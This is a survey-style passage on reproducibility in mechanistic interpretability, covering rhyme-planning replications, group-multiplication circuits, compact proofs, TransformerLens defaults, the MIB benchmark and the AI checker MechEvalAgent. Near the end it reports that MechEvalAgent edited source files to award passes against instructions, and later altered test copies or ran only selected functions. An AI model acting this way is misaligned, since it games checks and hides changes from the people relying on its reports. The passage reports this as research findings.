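The result at the newline is more informative. In a further analysis of 444 pairings of prompt and injected feature, injection at the newline never raised the probability of the injected word above about three times its tiny background level. Jacopin also examined every active feature at several positions. In Gemma, 0.28 per cent of the active features in the middle of a line were related to rhyme, but none of those at the newline were.

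Those prompts left the models little to plan, because the next word was already the rhyme. So Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, intervened at the final newline and let the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma, "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, but the steering had little effect on how the lines ended. The poem's own rhyme ended 188 of the lines, compared with 220 without steering. One of them read "Around the beach he soon found out."

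By the measure Jacopin had fixed in advance, 38 of the 720 steered lines ended in the injected rhyme group, compared with 21 without steering. Excluding lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. He also reports that the count falls from 17 to zero if lines containing "around" anywhere are excluded, but that zero means little because this rule leaves only 17 of the steered lines.

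### Replacing everything at the newline

All these experiments depend on the CLT having found the right features. For his last test, Jacopin used activation patching, which doesn't require finding features or choosing a steering strength. He wrote pairs of poems for Gemma 2 2B that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then copied the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, from one poem into the other.

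With patching, the fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, and the test could have detected a switching rate of 1.4 per cent. The patched vectors differed between the poems, so the newline contains some information about the previous line's ending, but the model made almost no use of it when choosing the rhyme.

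However, the patch left the last word of the third line unchanged, and the model can attend to that word directly. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the newline does not control the rhyme in this model, but it cannot show when the model chooses the rhyme. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation of his results but not an established finding.

### What Jacopin had to decide for himself

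The original figures are interactive, and according to Jacopin they come without steering strengths or baseline probabilities. He had to fill in several parts of the procedure:

- **Steering strength.** He tried eight values from 0.5 to 100. The best value ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination, so any single choice would have misrepresented most of them.
- **How to find features.** Anthropic started from a finished line and traced its causes backwards. Jacopin started from the features' decoder vectors and looked for those that push the output towards rhyming words. His search favours features that act just before a word appears, which is where he found the effect.
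- **Which feature to inject.** In one Qwen3 combination, replacing one plausible feature with another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase brought it only to 0.009.
- **What suppression does.** Anthropic suppressed features that were active. The features that Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the final token, so he was in effect pushing the model away from certain words, not removing a plan.

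The most serious difference is how the features were found. Jacopin says he could not use attribution graphs with these CLTs on consumer hardware. Circuit Tracer now supports CLTs, so a team with more powerful hardware may be able to search for features as Anthropic did.

Jacopin's earlier work shows how easily such an experiment can go wrong. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026) claimed to replicate the planning site in two open models. A note added in July withdrew part of the claim, because the effective position was the final prompt token, not the newline. The note also corrected an analysis that had read the residual stream after the MLP instead of before it, which made three rhyme features appear active when their true activations were zero. Checks on the decoder did not reveal the error, and Jacopin found it only by testing how well each reading reconstructed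 the MLP's output.

### Evidence from larger models

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They call a process planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning). The largest model does both in simple sentences. For example, its features for "accountant" lead it to write "an" instead of "a" before the noun.

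For couplets, they multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line by −3, and those of another rhyme's features by 7, using settings found by manual search. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without this intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

Steering also changed the rest of the line, but the new wording did not prepare for the new rhyme, since the steered model was equally likely to reach it after the original wording. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that writes most of the line with little planning, then retrieves the rhyme sound from earlier text near the end. Jacopin cites their study as reproducing rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders, but Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders and found forward planning without strong evidence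 of backward planning. They base their claim that planning grows with scale mainly on the simpler tasks.

Maar and colleagues used no transcoders and tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over 85 lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the two averages and added 1.5 times that vector at a single token. Their printed formula sums the activations instead of averaging them, so following it literally would produce a vector 85 times too long.

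Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. That could happen without planning, because a model that retrieves the rhyme only when it reaches the final word would retrieve the altered information. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the wording of the second line reflected the planned rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so they conclude that even the smallest models plan to some extent. Hanna and Ameisen's result can also be true, since a slight tendency in the wording would pass this test and could easily fail theirs.

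The newline results help explain why Jacopin found nothing there. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3 32B is larger than both. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to either the newline or the last word alone, it still planned well. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked both. Each position can therefore partly compensate for the other, so an experiment that changes only the newline may underestimate its role.

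Maar and colleagues' results also do not fully support the original claim, which was about planning particular words and not just rhyming sounds. In one experiment, steering towards "night" or "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

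Jacopin also tried Maar and colleagues' method on three models and got inconsistent results. Steering halved the rate of rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. He says he followed their exact protocol, but he intervened at a layer about 80 per cent of the way through each model. Maar and colleagues selected the best layer for each model and reported that steering on the last word usually works best in lower layers.

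### What a failed check on a smaller model can show

Jacopin's results cannot show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. He estimates that his models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller and that his CLTs have between a tenth and a two-thousandth as many features. He also searched for features differently. Any of these differences could explain why he found no plan at the newline, so he describes the claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. A positive result on a small model would not have confirmed the claim about Haiku either. His April paper obtained a curve of the right shape by intervening next to the output.

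The failed check shows that planning at the newline is not a general property of language models that can rhyme, since Gemma 2 2B rhymes without relying on that token. It also shows that researchers cannot use a spike at a single position to tell planning from improvisation without further controls. The evidence from Haiku is stronger than a spike alone, because the injected word appeared at the end of the line, whereas in the small models it usually came immediately after the intervention. Anthropic could still strengthen the Haiku evidence without releasing the model by publishing the steering strengths, the baseline probabilities and the results of injecting random features at the newline.

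An outside team would do better to test Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B than the models Jacopin used, because steering at the newline is already known to work in them. If the team used attribution graphs and found features for specific planned words at that token, it would have reproduced the main parts of the Haiku result in an open model. If it found none, it would be harder to attribute the earlier failures to small model size alone.

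## What does a mathematical specification settle?

Much of the guesswork in the rhyme experiments came from missing details such as steering strengths, which a complete formula would have supplied. But a formula can be exact about one part of a finding and leave the rest vague. An interpretability paper has at least three things to specify:

- **The measurement:** which activations to change, what to replace them with and how to score the result.
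- **The explanation:** what the network computes, and which of its parts carry out each step.
- **The assumptions:** what has to be true for the measurement to support the explanation.

The ablation formula for a circuit specifies only the measurement. Two teams could agree on every detail of the formula, get the same numbers and still disagree about what the network is doing. Something similar happened with small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group.

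### Two explanations of the same networks

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways to shuffle a pack of cards. The group S₅ contains the 120 ways to rearrange five things. The networks in this dispute have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They take two rearrangements and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

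Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

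The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

In the group of quarter-turns, the matrix for a turn of angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$. If the inputs are 90° and 180°, the right answer is 270°. Each candidate's score is the trace of the turn that remains after subtracting the candidate from 270°. The candidates 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° leave 270°, 180°, 90° and 0°, so they score 0, −2, 0 and 2. On S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in a network's output scores. When they kept only that part of the scores, the test loss fell by 70 per cent.

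In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for one representation whose "matrices" are the single numbers 1 and −1. Instead, the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A coset is a set such as "all the shuffles that move the bottom card to the top".

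Three cards are enough to show how such a neuron works. Suppose it tests whether two shuffles together move the bottom card to the top. The first shuffle sends the bottom card to some position, and the second brings a card to the top from some position. The bottom card ends up on top only if those two positions are the same. Give the top, middle and bottom positions the codes 2, 0 and −2, and let the neuron compute

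$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{code of the position the second shuffle takes from} - \text{code of the position the first shuffle sends to})$$

The result is zero if the positions match, so the neuron fires only if they differ. When it fires, the network can lower the score of every answer that moves the bottom card to the top. The neuron also does not fire when the difference is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, rule out every wrong answer.

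Stander and colleagues also had evidence for their account. In 126 of 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they considered strange and not predicted by the representation account. Both teams published their code, but rerunning it could not have resolved their disagreement about what the results meant.

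### An account that contains both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that all the networks they examined had both properties. Their explanation is that the network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute.

For three cards, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, one corner for each position in the pack. Every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so it is a matrix, as in the representation account. It also rearranges the three corners, and the cosets come from this rearrangement. The codes 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the corners measured along one side of the triangle. For S₅, the most common version has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

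In general, the score for answer $z$ given inputs $x$ and $y$ (with $y$ performed first) is a sum over pairs of these vectors:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the direction along which the network measures the vectors, and each pair $b, b'$ corresponds to a neuron or a few neurons that act together. With three cards, vectors of length 1 and the codes above, the right answer scores 4 for any input shuffles, two of the wrong answers score 1, and the other three score −2.

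The formula describes the ReLU step, which Chughtai and colleagues had treated as a black box, and how neurons combine, which Stander and colleagues had not determined. Many sets of weights would fit their description without solving the task. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The common one needs at least five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

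Wu and colleagues also tried Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. The numbers modulo 53 form a group whose only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the coset explanation cannot apply. Every intervention still had the same kind of effect as on S₅. Reversing the sign of one input's weights cut accuracy to zero, reversing both left it almost perfect, and using the absolute value lowered the loss. The interventions on S₅ are therefore poor evidence for cosets, because a network that works differently gives the same results.

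The first two papers studied the same task and architecture, but each team found a real property of the weights and mistook it for the whole algorithm. Lan and colleagues, who open their case for auditing with this dispute, say instead that the experimental methods made the two papers incomparable.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote verifiers. A verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A bad explanation can make this figure uselessly low but never too high. The program works in four steps:

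1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong answer in that network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce the margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

In the three-card example, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3 for all 36 pairs of shuffles, so the program only has to compute it once. If each real score is within 1 of the ideal, the right answer's score could drop by 1 and a wrong answer's could rise by 1, but the right answer would still win. If the scores could be off by 2, the verifier couldn't guarantee anything, even for a network that never makes a mistake.

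Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the verifiers with a program that tries every input.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | The cube of the group's size |
| The unified explanation | 50.4% | The square |
| Cosets | 0% | The square |

Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the verifier for the unified explanation took 0.75 seconds. Its guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as not using the same direction $a$ for every pair of vectors. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. The team therefore learned from the failed guarantees which networks it did not yet understand.

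The guarantee of zero for cosets is weaker evidence. A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to use the explanation. Wu and colleagues had to turn a verbal account into a program and assume the worst about everything it left open, and they acknowledge that some of those assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh. A different translation of the account could have given a different guarantee. The comparison also has no verifier for the representation account.

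### How much a short proof can guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. The record of a verifier's run and an argument that the verifier is sound together form a mathematical proof about the network. The proof's length is roughly proportional to the verifier's running time. If an explanation captures what the network does, it should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input but guarantees nearly the same accuracy.

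Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. Their 102 proof strategies use different amounts of this explanation. Three of them appear below, with results averaged over 151 models.

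| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Separates the model into its paths and checks each one | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also uses the structure found within the paths | 70.2% | About 2 million |

Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation" because everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever value would most reduce the model's performance. The guarantee holds in the worst case, so researchers don't have to choose between zero, mean and resample ablation.

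The drawback is that the guarantee must count every small error against the model, even though these errors might largely cancel out in practice. The worst-case error grows quickly as it passes through more components, and can make the guarantee worthless even when the actual errors are small. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to the method.

### Hypotheses that a program can test

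Other methods require a formal explanation but test it on sampled inputs instead of proving a guarantee. In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the researcher draws a simplified diagram of the computation and states which part of the network corresponds to each node. The diagram implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given part.

Suppose a network decides whether the sum of two numbers is even, and the hypothesis is that one component records only whether the first number is odd. If so, the component's activations for 3 and 7 should be interchangeable. The program tests this by running the network on an input that starts with 3, substituting the component's activation from an input that starts with 7, and checking whether the network still performs as well. Variengien's two scores for the IOI circuit came from two such hypotheses, which differed in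 their claims about the MLPs. Writing them in this form at least made that difference clear.

Causal abstraction is a more general definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, under which corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) applies this definition to IOI, using an algorithm with one internal variable that records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

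To test this, the program runs the network on one sentence but replaces the supposed variable with its value from a sentence where the giver was named in the other position. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer with the giver's name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the usual method trains an "alignment map". This map rewrites the activations in new coordinates, where the program can swap the variable before converting everything back. Most researchers allow only linear maps. (Sutter and colleagues noticed that the paper behind the method describes the maps as rotations, while its code uses orthogonal matrices, which include reflections. This discrepancy makes no difference to what the maps can do.)

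### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that lead to that answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

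Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. With non-linear maps, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on IOI, even though they cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. With linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect score only after full training.

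In a test with a smaller network, one algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, including the flexible ones. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small to extract the necessary information.

The claim "this network implements algorithm A" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says which maps were allowed, just as a faithfulness score is incomplete without a description of the ablation. Allowing only linear maps makes the claim meaningful again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. A second team can at least run the same search on an untrained network and see how much of the score remains. Even with strict limits on the maps, several algorithms may fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues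 found in their tiny XOR networks.

### A definition that depends on how finely nodes are drawn

A formal definition can also fail to capture the idea that motivated it. Wang and colleagues wanted the IOI circuit to be minimal, meaning that it contains no irrelevant nodes. They formalised this by requiring that for every node $v$ in the circuit $C$, there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which

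$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large, where $F$ is the score on the task. In words, removing the node must matter, at least once some other nodes are gone.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, tested this definition on an invented circuit. Node A does the whole task. Two more nodes always output −1 and +1 respectively, and these values cancel when the circuit adds up the outputs.

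| How the circuit is drawn | Effect of removing a node | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | Removing any one of them cuts the score from 1 to 0 | Yes |
| A and O, where O combines −1 and +1 | Removing O never changes the score | No |

The computation is the same in both rows, and A alone would be enough. But splitting the useless node O into two halves makes a failing circuit pass the test. A minimality result therefore depends on whether the researcher treats layers, heads or neurons as nodes. Niels and Iván suggest testing the removal of every subset of nodes, not just single ones.

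In their second example, the prose contradicts itself about whether a circuit is minimal, but anyone can settle the question from the formula in a few lines. They add a node that sums −1 and +1 before passing the result on, and argue that the circuit is then no longer minimal because removing the new node has no effect. One sentence says "minimal" instead, apparently by mistake. By the formula, the circuit is minimal. Once the −1 node is gone, removing the new node as well raises the score from 0 to 1, so the new node passes the test.

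### Stating the assumptions

Even when a hypothesis and its measurement are both exact, they support a causal conclusion only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. For the IOI circuit, they list three: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score does not establish any of these.

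They propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They recognise that authors could fill such a section with boilerplate.

Lin and Liu's survey evidence is limited. One coder examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. The count of papers that substituted a score for assumptions was between 19 and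 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. This is unfair, because Wang and colleagues documented backup heads and tested their circuit for missing parts. The missing section is a real gap, but some authors have examined the assumptions under other names.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at the wording of claims. They distinguish three levels of evidence, illustrated here with a model that refuses some requests:

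- **Association:** an activation predicts whether the model refuses.
- **Intervention:** changing the activation changes how often it refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, a different activation would have made it refuse.

In what they call a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of the evidence with the level of the language for 186 claims in 50 papers. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. In a typical example, researchers show that an ablation changes behaviour on average, then say they have found "the" circuit. The proportion depends on how strictly one reads ordinary verbs. For instance, "encodes" was placed at the counterfactual level, though many authors may mean something weaker. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

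### From toy networks to language models

Researchers have tested formal hypotheses on real language models. Variengien applied causal scrubbing to GPT-2 small, and Lin and Liu cite a 2023 study that used alignment maps to look for simple algorithms in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. These tests show how well a hypothesis holds on the sampled inputs, under the chosen map or diagram.

The proofs by Gross, Wu and their colleagues cover only one-layer networks on toy tasks. Larger models have many more components through which worst-case errors can grow. A proof also needs a formal statement of what counts as good performance. Such a statement is easy to write for multiplying permutations or finding the largest of four numbers, but much harder for most of what people ask a language model to do.

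## Do shared libraries, benchmarks and AI checkers catch the errors?

Researchers cannot yet prove much about a full-sized language model, so they guard against mistakes in more ordinary ways. Many use the same software library, some submit their methods to a common benchmark, and since early 2026 AI agents have rerun interpretability experiments to look for errors.

### A library that rewrites the model

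TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and changing a language model's activations. Its original loader takes a model's published weights and, by default, alters them to make the model easier to interpret. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for that loader, describes four such changes and one change to the input. (The unembedding in the table is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.)

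| Default | What it does | What it changes in an otherwise untouched run |
|---|---|---|
| Fold layer normalisation | Moves the normalisation's learned weights into the next layer | The vector passed to the next layer, but no logits |
| Centre the writing weights | Subtracts the mean from whatever each component adds to the residual stream | The residual stream, but no logits |
| Fold value biases | Moves a constant out of each head and into a bias for the whole layer | Each head's output, but no logits |
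| Centre the unembedding | Shifts all the logits for a token position by the same amount | The logits, but not their differences or the probabilities |
| Add a start token | Puts a special marker before the text | Potentially everything |

Layer normalisation first subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard length, giving $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight $w$ and adds a learned offset $b$. The next layer multiplies by its own matrix $W$ and adds a bias $c$. *further comments*, an explanatory file from the project, shows how to combine these steps:

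$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + c = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + (bW + c)$$

Suppose $\hat{x}$ is (1, −1), $w$ is (2, 0.5), the next layer adds its two inputs, and there are no offsets. Without folding, the next layer receives (2, −0.5) and returns 1.5. With folding, it receives (1, −1), and its new weights of 2 and 0.5 again give 1.5. The model behaves identically, but an SAE trained on vectors from the unfolded model would get the wrong input from a model loaded with folding.

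Centring has a similar effect. If a head writes (3, 1, 2) to the residual stream, centring turns this into (1, −1, 0). The next layer normalisation would have subtracted the mean anyway, so later components compute the same values. But the length of the head's contribution falls from 3.7 to 1.4, which matters to anyone comparing how much different heads write. (Models with RMS normalisation, which rescales without subtracting the mean, need the centring switched off.)

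An intervention can break these equivalences. Suppose a head outputs 5, of which 2 is a constant it adds for any text. Zero ablation removes all 5 with the original weights, but only 3 with the processed weights, because the constant 2 is now in the layer's bias. Mean ablation gives the same result with either set of weights, because the constant survives in both. Zero ablation results for heads can therefore depend on how the model was loaded, and a paper that omits this detail leaves the experiment underspecified.

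The loader adds the start token even for models trained without one. The stated reason is that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information about whatever token is there. But the loader adds the start token only to text, not to a list of token numbers, so two programs that seem to run the same prompt can differ by one token, which shifts every later position by one. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting.

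A start token can also hide a fault. Llama2-7b's start token kept the faulty ROME code from breaking the model on the facts that broke GPT-2 XL.

### Defaults that change with the version

Updating a library can change an experiment even when the researcher's code stays the same. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, the library stopped adding the start token by default for Bloom models in late 2.x versions and for Qwen models in version 2.11.0. Version 2.15.1 corrected how the library encodes token positions in Llama models.

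A larger change came in April 2026. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the original loader required the project to rewrite every type of model in its own code, and any departure from the standard version could cause bugs. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the model code from Hugging Face, the usual distributor of open models, and adds ways to read and edit activations. It leaves the weights unchanged unless the user runs a separate command to apply the old processing. Larson's announcement names three of the old weight changes but omits the folding of value biases, the one that affects zero ablation.

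Some analyses need the old processing, including the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final state, and direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the components that contributed to it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says these produce "different (wrong) attributions" with raw weights. It advises against the processing for anyone who wants logits that match Hugging Face's. Centring the unembedding causes the mismatch, but the page wrongly attributes it to folding, which it also calls mathematically equivalent.

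Someone who updates an old notebook and forgets the extra command may not notice the mistake. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old names for activations still work in the new loader, so the notebook could run to the end on unprocessed weights. But the compatibility page says the old names become available only after the command, so the program would stop with an error. The new loader also still adds a start token when it analyses text, but ignores the option to add one when it generates text. A researcher who generates a sentence with GPT-2 and then analyses it may therefore be studying a slightly different input.

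Even equivalent weights can give different results because computers round their arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks get the token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision for such models.

Sharing a library is still useful because two teams that use the same version with the same settings will agree on dozens of choices that neither would have thought to write down, and a bug fixed once is fixed for everyone who updates. Circuit Tracer has made attribution graphs available to people who could not have built the tools themselves. But a shared library also spreads its mistakes. One documented objective crashed every one of Mahale's searches that used it. The crashes made that bug obvious, whereas an unsuitable default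 produces a plausible number that a second team using the same library will also get. For the parts of an experiment that the library handles, such agreement is closer to a rerun than to a reimplementation.

### MIB's fixed conditions

A benchmark can standardize more of the experiment than a library does. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives every method the same models, tasks and counterfactual inputs (the altered prompts that supply replacement activations). It also defines the scores and keeps a private test set so that developers cannot tune their methods to it.

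One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. MIB measures each method's circuits at a range of sizes instead of letting its developers pick one. If $f_k$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f_k|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and another's had 1.5, the second method would win on CPR, 1.5 to 0.9, and the first would win on CMD, 0.1 to 0.5. The distinction would have helped with the IOI circuit, whose score of close to 150 per cent in Miller and colleagues' edge test looks excellent on CPR and poor on CMD.

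Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best on this track. The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in a sum. A supervised method that trains a linear alignment map did best there. SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons, which would have been hard to establish if each paper had used its own test.

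MIB can rank methods because it tests them all with the same free parameters, but the ranking may not hold under other settings. For example, a method that finds the best circuits under counterfactual ablation might do worse under mean ablation. A method's good score also doesn't show that a particular paper used it correctly.

### An AI agent that runs the experiments

MechEvalAgent does check individual projects. Bai and colleagues built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

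- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the results and the code matches the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a new session that has the plan and code, but not the final report, gets results within 5 per cent of the original.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model or new data.

They tested it on 30 research projects, 20 of which an AI research agent had produced.

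| Ten projects of each type | Examples | Average share of checks passed | Time a human judge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replications of published work | IOI, modular addition | 75.0% | 1.0 hour |
| Open-ended agent projects | Sarcasm, misspelt words | 75.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Human-written repositories | ROME, how models track characters' beliefs | 78.9% | 3.35 hours |

Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. These figures sound worse than they are, partly because Bai and colleagues ran the checker three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. The reproducibility list also includes redundant code and blocks that stop with an error, and the research agents often made such an error early on and fixed it in the next block. The most common coherence failure was having no error bars or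 significance test, which affected all 20 agent projects and four of the ten human ones.

Other failures were more serious. One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model on an acronym task, but the checker got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In the IOI replication, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two published experiments, and another contained a malformed notebook file that would not open.

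To test MechEvalAgent, three people evaluated the same projects with the same checklists. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. In one of the 20 it missed, a research agent had presented +0.13 as a neuron's average effect, although the figure came from a single translation task. In another project, a human judge criticised a research agent for switching models without justification, but MechEvalAgent identified from the code that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load.

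The human judges co-wrote the paper, and only one of them examined each project. They also rated the checker's explanations, at more than 4.7 out of 5 on average. So nobody independent confirmed that the 51 extra problems were real, and some were matters of interpretation. For example, the checker counted code copied for a new input as redundant and the humans did not, so the two agreed on redundancy in only 30 to 40 per cent of projects. The paper's appendix also gives averages per project for problems that only the checker found, but these imply a total of about 137 problems, not 51. The averages probably cover all the problems, since the humans and the checker found 138 between them.

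The checker agreed with the humans more than 80 per cent of the time on each subject, and 89.4 per cent overall when an item failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it. Two restricted versions, one that saw only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it, agreed with the humans about 45 per cent of the time on average. Both failed too many items. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because a checker that cannot run a program can hardly tell whether it runs. But reading alone also worked poorly on SciCoQA, where even the best language models missed most of the real discrepancies.

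When MechEvalAgent ran a project's code in early trials, it sometimes changed the source files so that it could award a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files, but it still occasionally altered the copy it was testing, or ran selected functions instead of the whole program. An agent that repairs code without reporting it can make a failed rerun succeed. MechEvalAgent's checks took under half an hour for most agent projects and about an hour for a human repository, so a team could run the agent before publication and have a person check each reported fault.

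ROME's repository was one of the ten written by humans. The paper does not report whether MechEvalAgent noticed the mismatched keys. They would have been a good test because the faulty code runs without an error and reproduces the published scores.

### Agents that start from the claim

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems only the claim to be tested from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, with no access to the paper or its code. (This Wang is not the author of the IOI paper.) Each system had to design its own experiment, so these were attempts to reach the same conclusion by a new method.

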